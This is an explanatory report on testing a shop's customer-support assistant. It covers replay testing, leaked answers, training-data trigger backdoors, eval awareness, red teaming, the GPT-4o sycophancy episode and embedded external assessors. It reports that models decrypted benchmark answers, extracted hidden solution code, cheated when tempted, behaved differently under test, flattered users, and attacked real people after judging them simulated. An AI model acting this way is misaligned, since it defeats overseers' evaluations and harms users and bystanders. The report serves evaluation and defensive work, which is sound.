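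Thirteen comparisons are not many, but the result makes sense. A suite of past failures can show whether old faults have returned, but it contains no ordinary requests, so it can't show how often the new model will fail on them.

Replay can also underestimate how often a behavior occurs. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service.

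A few hundred replayed conversations would probably include someone returning a gift, but finding rare faults takes many more. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 35 replies in 100,000, a team must replay about 8,500 conversations. A shop with 200 conversations a day would need six weeks to collect that many. It would also have to give the assistant simulated tools so that the test doesn't issue real refunds. Replay therefore suits a change of model better than a nightly run.

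### Leaked answers

A test case loses its value if the model can look up the expected answer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines a benchmark that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues have revealed some of the answers, and a model can come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. NIST calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers did not mean to provide and that a realistic setting would not contain.

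Leaked answers can also enter a model's training data, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Answers are harder to hide from an agent that can run programs. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The shop's suite is less exposed than a public benchmark, but it can still leak. A rented judge receives each question with its expected output, so the shop should check whether its contract lets the provider train on them. A colleague might also save the test file in the folder of policy documents that the assistant searches. The assistant might then find the expected output for each test question.

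### Prompts tuned to the tests

A suite can also become too easy even if its tests never leak, because developers keep changing the system until it passes. If the assistant fails the kettle test, a developer might add an instruction that customers can't return kettles after five weeks. The test then passes, but the assistant may still accept the return of a blender bought five weeks ago.

Even developers who never write such an instruction can end up with a misleading pass rate. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the prompt, each of which would pass 90% of all relevant questions. On a suite of 50 questions, each version passes 45 on average, but some do better by luck. If their results are independent, the best of the ten passes about 48. The developer picks that version and reports a 96% pass rate, but it would probably pass only about 45 of 50 new questions. PRISM's automatic prompt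 repairs carry the same risk.

The standard remedy is to keep some *held-out* cases that developers never see. If the system passes the visible cases much more often than equally difficult held-out ones, the team has probably tuned it to them. A small held-out set reveals only heavy tuning, though. With 20 held-out cases and a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a difference between 96% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

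Held-out cases also become less reliable over time, because each time a team picks the version with the best held-out score, it tunes the system slightly to those cases too. To limit this, the shop could run them only before major releases and tell developers the total score without showing which cases failed.

### Refreshing the suite without losing the trend

Replacing old cases with new ones helps against leakage and tuning and keeps the suite closer to what customers now ask, but pass rates from before and after the change are no longer comparable, as with Maiorano's growing suite.

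A team can reduce this problem by running the old and new suites on the same version of the system. If 47 of the shop's old cases pass and only 44 of the new ones do, the new suite is harder or the difference is due to chance, since the assistant hasn't changed. Several runs of both suites would show which is more likely. The shop can then start a new trend line at the new suite's usual score.

A team with 50 test cases could keep 30 unchanged and replace five of the other 20 every three months. The 30 would show a long-term trend, and the rest would provide fresh evidence. However, developers have had the most time to tune the system to the permanent cases, so the pass rate on those cases can stay steady while performance slowly declines elsewhere. If that happens while each new batch does worse than the last, the team should check whether the new cases are harder before relying on the steady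 pass rate.

The shop should also keep the refusal cases that always pass, but it can report them separately from the pass rate.

### Behaviour that appears only on a rare input

OWASP recommends continuous validation partly as a defence against tampering. But an attacker who tampers with a model's training data may plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. For example, the shop's assistant might approve any refund when a customer's message contains a certain three-word phrase, and otherwise answer normally. All 50 test cases would pass every night because none of them contains the phrase.

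Guessing the phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences. A program that tried a million every night would need more than 2,700 years to try them all.

Statistical limits on the failure rate don't help either, because they apply only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it in every message, however rarely ordinary customers use it.

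The test data also needs protection. Someone who can read the tests can make a tampered model behave well on those prompts, and someone who can edit them can change an expected output so that bad behaviour passes. OWASP lists test data, training data and the model itself among the assets a security programme should cover. OWASP's *Development-time threats* adds that a leak of such data can expose company secrets or personal information. At the shop, the colleague who uploads policies doesn't need permission to edit the tests, and a second person can approve any change to an expected output.

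Storing the tests apart from the model, as OWASP advises, does little against a planted trigger phrase, because an attacker can pick an odd phrase and safely assume, without seeing the tests, that none of them contains it.

Measures outside the test suite offer better protection. OWASP considers the origin of data and models central to supply-chain security, and it advises treating a model's output as untrusted if the model or its training data is untrusted. The shop could program its refund tool to check the purchase date and reject orders that are too old, whatever the assistant has decided. The trigger would then make the assistant promise a refund wrongly, but the shop would not pay it. People who search for strange behaviour may also find a trigger, though they face the same enormous number of possibilities.

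### Models that recognise a test

All of the tests so far rely on the system behaving the same way in a test as it does with customers. Some models now detect signs that they are being tested, though they may not act differently because of it.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition of tests in several ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the tested model's reasoning for mentions of alignment testing, which examines whether a model acts as its developers intend, and of "metagaming", reasoning about how people or software oversee the model's work.

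| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned alignment testing unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

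The model could recognise nearly every test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It rarely or never mentioned alignment testing unprompted, except in the tests for scheming. The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, which is another advantage of testing on real use.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

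The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond.

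Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed it a lot, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

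An experiment by peralice points the other way. In one artificial situation that tempted models to cheat, adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the purpose of the test, so the result does not clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen. It comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, so the low rates in obvious tests may understate how often it cheats.

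Developers could publish more about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. That information is needed to correct a test score for awareness.

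During a security exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pass in which the model thought it was being tested deserves more caution, because the model might have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real.

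### Whether this affects routine product tests

None of these studies examined the nightly suite of a support assistant. Most of the shop's tests are probably little affected, since a question about the return period should get the same answer whether it comes from a real customer or a test. Agents that write code are a greater concern, given the 29% rate of metagaming on SWE-Bench. The shop's refusal tests are also more likely to be affected than its other tests, because a stranger who claims to be the manager and asks for a discount code looks a lot like a test.

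The shop can check how recognisable its tests are by removing customers' details from 50 real conversations, mixing them with 50 test conversations, and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model is right much more than half the time, its explanations may show what to change, such as an order number like 12345 or a customer who never makes a spelling mistake. Staff can then write a more realistic version of each case with the same expected output, and run both on the same night. If the pass rates differ consistently, the realistic version is the better guide to what customers will get.

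## Expert red teaming and how to divide the work

The shop's nightly suite missed the privacy fault, which a specialist might have found in an afternoon by posing as someone who had received a toaster as a gift. But once the shop adds a test case about a gift, the suite can detect the fault within days if a new model brings it back, while the specialist might not return for six months.

Scheduled tests are therefore a cheap way to check often whether known failures have returned, while expert red teaming is an expensive way to find out occasionally what else can go wrong. Suppose a specialist charges $1,200 a day and has 100 conversations with the assistant each day. Each conversation costs $12, or 2,400 times as much as one output in the nightly run. For that price, the shop gets a tester who can respond to what the assistant says. If it mentions who bought the toaster, for example, she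 can ask for his address next.

Spending more on each method also has different effects. Running the 50 cases more often shortens the time that a returning fault goes unnoticed, but it reveals no new kind of fault. More expert days do reveal new faults, though fewer each day. If the assistant has $H$ hidden faults, and an expert has a chance $q$ of finding any one of them on a given day, the expected number she finds in $n$ days is

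$$F(n) = H\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)$$

If a model has 20 hidden faults and an expert red teamer has a 10% chance each day of finding each remaining one, she finds an average of two on the first day, 1.3 on the fifth and 0.3 on the twentieth.

### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had examined more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned.

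One lesson is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined. If a new model can do things that earlier models could not, there may be no dataset for the harm it could cause. For example, the prospect of more persuasive models led the team to investigate whether a scammer could use one to hold spoken conversations with victims.

The harm also depends on where people use a model. A mistake that hardly matters in a short story could be dangerous in a summary of a patient's records. The team therefore starts with the damage a product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. At the shop, it would start with a wrong refund or a disclosed address rather than a list of well-known tricks. Some faults are outside the model. One video product contained an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw, which no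 benchmark of the model's answers would have revealed.

As Microsoft released more AI products, testing them entirely by hand became impractical. Its red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that can write variations of a prompt, run whole conversations and score the replies. This lets the team cover more risks and repeat a prompt often enough to estimate how frequently it causes a failure. The team needed that repetition to test an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, and ran each one 50 times. People then labelled the images by hand.

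Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation should not replace human judgement. Model judges worked well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations, the team needed subject experts to assess content that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate.

Cultural knowledge matters because people in different countries may consider different things harmful. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stages of training used only English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team does not assume that this holds for languages with much less training text. Translating English test prompts would also miss harms that arise only in another country's politics or customs.

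Emotional judgement was most clearly needed in conversations with users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or spoke of self-harm. The team was writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The shop could face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a customer writes that the lid of her kettle came off and scalded her son, and asks how to return it. If the assistant gives the correct address and return period but says nothing about the boy, the reply passes every check, though a person reading it would probably wince.

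These lessons are one team's account of its own work, not a controlled comparison of people and software. Model judges have improved greatly since October 2024, so some of the specialised tasks may no longer need an expert for every answer. The point about emotional judgement will probably hold for longer, because a person's reaction is what the test is meant to measure. A model can predict that reaction, but somebody still has to check the predictions against people's actual reactions.

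### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming falls between a fixed suite and an expert. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes its usual design. A person sets an objective, and an *attack model* writes messages meant to achieve it. The *target* (the system under test) replies, and a *judge model* decides whether the reply is unacceptable. In many versions, the attack model then uses the reply to write a better message.

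The review recommends a modern model as the judge but notes that older models often make better attackers, because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful prompts.

The shop could set the objective "get a refund that the policy does not allow" and have software play 1,000 different customers overnight. This would cost far less than hiring a specialist and, unlike the nightly suite, would produce conversations nobody had written in advance. But it mostly finds new ways of causing a harm that somebody has already named. If the judge's instructions cover only refunds, the software could trigger the toaster reply and not report it.

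Searching for new wordings is worthwhile because a system can learn to resist the old ones. The review cites experiments in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although almost no failures had been reported for the same defences on fixed tests. If the shop's assistant refuses the same fake-manager message every night, that is good evidence that it resists that message, but weak evidence that it would resist other wordings.

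The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack messages that produce an unacceptable reply. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate may change when a team repeats the session, so they suggest averaging several runs. The rate also depends on the messages. A banking chatbot might have a low rate merely because few of the attacks involved banking, so comparing the rates of two products can be misleading.

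The judge is another source of error. In one experiment the review cites, modest changes to the style of the replies increased a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. The shop's judge, with its 5% false alarm rate, would also produce about 50 false findings from 1,000 simulated customers, and a person would have to read them.

### 214,271 attempts on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues work for the security company Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a website where people try to break into systems built on language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over the 400 days ending in March 2025. The reported success rates are 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

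These percentages are the shares of user-and-challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated group includes 160 purely automated pairs and 187 hybrid pairs, in which the user worked partly by hand. The purely automated pairs succeeded 76.9% of the time and the hybrids 63.1%. Automated approaches did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall difference is not simply due to people automating the easy ones.

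The difference may still be due to who automates. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The sorting method makes this problem worse because its first step labelled every session with ten or fewer attempts as manual. A visitor who tried five times and left would normally count as a manual failure, so the comparison is partly between people who persisted and people who did not.

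Some of the paper's other figures seem inconsistent. It gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but at that rate 868 sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. If its average of 8.0 attempts per manual session is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72. The paper also describes successful manual work as 5.2 times faster than automated work, but its median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes give a ratio of almost eight. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely bother to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which method is faster on the same problem.

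Crucible's challenges resemble only part of an expert's work. Each has a definite goal, usually to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag, and software immediately confirms whether the user has succeeded. This confirmation lets an automated attack try hundreds of variations. A red teamer at the shop has no flag to look for, so she has to notice that naming the buyer of a toaster is a problem, then persuade the shop that it matters.

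The study is thus reasonable evidence that automation helps once somebody has defined the failure and built a reliable check for it. It doesn't measure how well people or programs discover failures that nobody has defined. The users were people who chose to visit the site, so the 47.6% is not a success rate for experts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

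OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. The automated evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Bullwinkel and colleagues had criticised the same emphasis in AI safety research a few months earlier, arguing that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident.

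OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed this unease against good test results and released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

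Several training changes probably contributed, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time helps to find causes, but a team also has to test the combination it releases.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test may have had the same weakness, since a user can enjoy flattery in one conversation but be worse off after a month of it.

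The experts had only a vague feeling, and OpenAI does not report how often they have had similar feelings about updates that turned out well, so we can't conclude that the experts were right and the numbers were wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about eight bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 23% chance of a serious problem. That risk is far too high to ignore, though it doesn't justify cancelling every update that makes testers uneasy.

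A better response is to delay the release and test for whatever made the testers uneasy. OpenAI could have asked them which replies bothered them, written a few dozen prompts in which a user wants approval for a bad idea, and compared the old and new models' answers. This would have taken a few days at most, and the old model was still available.

OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes.

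### What experts miss

An expert's report is good evidence that a failure can happen, but experts usually test too few samples to show how often it does. If a specialist tries a prompt three times and sees one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Even 100 conversations in a day without a failure only show that the average failure rate on the kinds of conversation she tried is probably below 3%.

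Her findings can also be hard to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast harmful answers with ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce and explain. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it did or which similar prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful. At OpenAI, experienced testers tried the same model and ended up with different concerns.

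The team can at least use such differences to estimate what its experts have missed. Suppose two specialists test the shop's assistant separately. One finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second specialist found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of

$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Together they found ten, so about two remain. If only one fault were on both lists, the estimate would be 48, and most faults would still be hidden. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it tends to be too low because faults that are easy for one expert to find are usually easy for the other.

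Red-teaming findings also go out of date, because a new model may remove many of the reported faults and add others. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red teaming, especially after a structural change to the product, but few organisations can afford to bring experts back after every change.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

An expert can report a failure only if she recognises it as one. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by researchers at the institute Data & Society, treats who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects as central questions about red teaming. A company decides much of this when it chooses the testers and writes their instructions.

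In the toaster example, a sales manager might consider the reply helpful because the customer asked about an order and got full details. A privacy specialist would call it a disclosure of personal data. The man who bought the toaster has the most to lose if he did not want the price known, but he isn't part of the conversation, so no tester will represent his interests unless someone at the shop thinks of him.

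The same question arises in the GPT-4o case. Trial users approved of the update, but some testers had doubts, and OpenAI's published model principles discouraged sycophancy. If user approval had defined success, the update would not have counted as a failure. OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

A wider range of testers is more likely to notice a given harm, which is one reason the UNESCO playbook recommends varied participants. Variety doesn't settle what to do when testers disagree, however. For example, a shop could invite ten customers to try its assistant and learn that four find it too blunt and three find it too chatty. The owner would still have to decide, but she could record whose objection she overruled.

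### Outside assessors who stay for months

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the companies for longer periods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the most serious failures could happen during that use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a tester cannot see by talking to the model.

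On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. The staff will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models.

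Transluce's task is closer to scheduled testing, because its staff will assess the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December 2026. The staff will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and many records from earlier runs. They will use these to judge how well the evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, which an outsider could not do from the published scores alone.

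These stays fall between periodic and continuous testing. Over six weeks or four months, assessors may see several versions of a model and ask follow-up questions about each. After they leave, their findings start to go out of date, as any other expert's would. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such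 assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators with fuller access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

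### Turning findings into tests and sending alarms to experts

The shop can use each method to improve the other. Suppose the specialist reports the toaster conversation. Staff run it 50 more times, and the assistant names the buyer in 31 of them. The shop now has a measured failure rate of 62% instead of a single report.

Next, somebody with authority over the policy decides what the assistant should do. Here, they might decide that a person returning a gift can have store credit, but the assistant must not reveal who bought it or what the buyer paid. Staff write several test cases, such as a wedding present and a birthday gift from a colleague, and keep one or two hidden from the developers. They also run the check on the bad replies they have collected, to confirm that each one fails.

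Then the developers fix the fault and run the whole suite, because a fix may introduce new risks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues warn. For example, if the developers tell the assistant never to discuss who placed an order, it may refuse to tell customers about their own orders. Microsoft's team red teamed and repaired its Phi-3 models in repeated rounds.

For hostile conversations, the shop should save the specialist's objective as well as her exact messages, and from time to time use automated red teaming to look for other wordings that achieve the same objective. If it finds one, it should add that conversation to the nightly suite.

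Scheduled tests also create work for experts. Most alarms don't need an expert, since an employee can recognise when the cause is a changed returns policy or an outdated test. An expert is more useful when several unrelated cases start failing for no known reason, or when a refusal case fails even once.

Some of the best leads come from changes that are not failures. Suppose the behavioural drift statistic shows that the assistant now answers three product-safety questions it used to hand over to a person. The answers might all be correct, but the shop has only three tests in this area, so a specialist should spend her next day testing it.

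### A year's budget for the shop

Suppose the shop pays staff $30 an hour and specialists $1,200 a day. Suppose also that the assistant has 20 hidden faults, and each day of specialist work has a 10% chance of finding any given one. Most of the faults concern uncommon questions, so each costs the shop only $1,000 a year. Turning a finding into test cases takes two hours of staff time, or $60, which leaves a benefit of $940 per fault in the first year.

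On average, the fifth specialist day finds 1.31 faults, worth about $1,230, and the sixth finds 1.18, worth about $1,110. Since a day costs $1,200, the shop should stop after five. By then the specialists will have found about eight of the 20 faults.

| Work | Assumptions | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly suite | One run per case, 20 reruns of each failure | $128 |
| Reading alarms and a sample of passes | 20 minutes a day | $3,650 |
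| Automated red teaming | 1,000 conversations a month at three cents each | $360 |
| Reading the conversations it flags | 50 a month, two minutes each | $600 |
| Specialists | Five days | $6,000 |
| Turning findings into test cases | Eight findings | $480 |
| Total | | about $11,200 |

Computing accounts for only about 4% of the total, so running the suite less often would save almost nothing. The shop has to ration people's time instead.

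Dropping the nightly tests and relying on the specialists would cost more than it saved. Suppose the specialists come twice a year, and four faults a year cost $20 a day each, as in the earlier calculation of the best interval between tests. If nobody else noticed these faults, each would last 91 days on average, and the four would cost $7,300. Nightly tests that catch each fault in three days would reduce that to $240. The saving of about $7,060 is nearly twice the cost of running the suite and reading its results.

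The shop should schedule specialists' visits around changes rather than at fixed intervals, ideally before a new model goes live and before the assistant gains a new power, such as issuing refunds without approval. It should choose specialists according to the harms it is worried about. A consumer lawyer might spend a day on faulty goods, and a security tester two days on customers' data.

Some of the experts may already work at the shop. A customer-service employee knows what makes customers angry and costs $240 a day. If she finds half as many faults per day as a specialist, each fault still costs well under half as much to find. She is less likely to notice a breach of consumer law, so the shop still needs some outside help.

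The result depends heavily on what a hidden fault costs. At $10,000 a year per fault, as might happen at a bank, 27 specialist days would pay for themselves. At $100, even the first day would cost more than it saved. But these figures include only the shop's own losses. If the assistant gives a stranger a customer's address, the shop may lose one customer's business, while the customer may have to move house. A shop that considers only its own losses when setting its budget will buy too little red teaming for faults like that.
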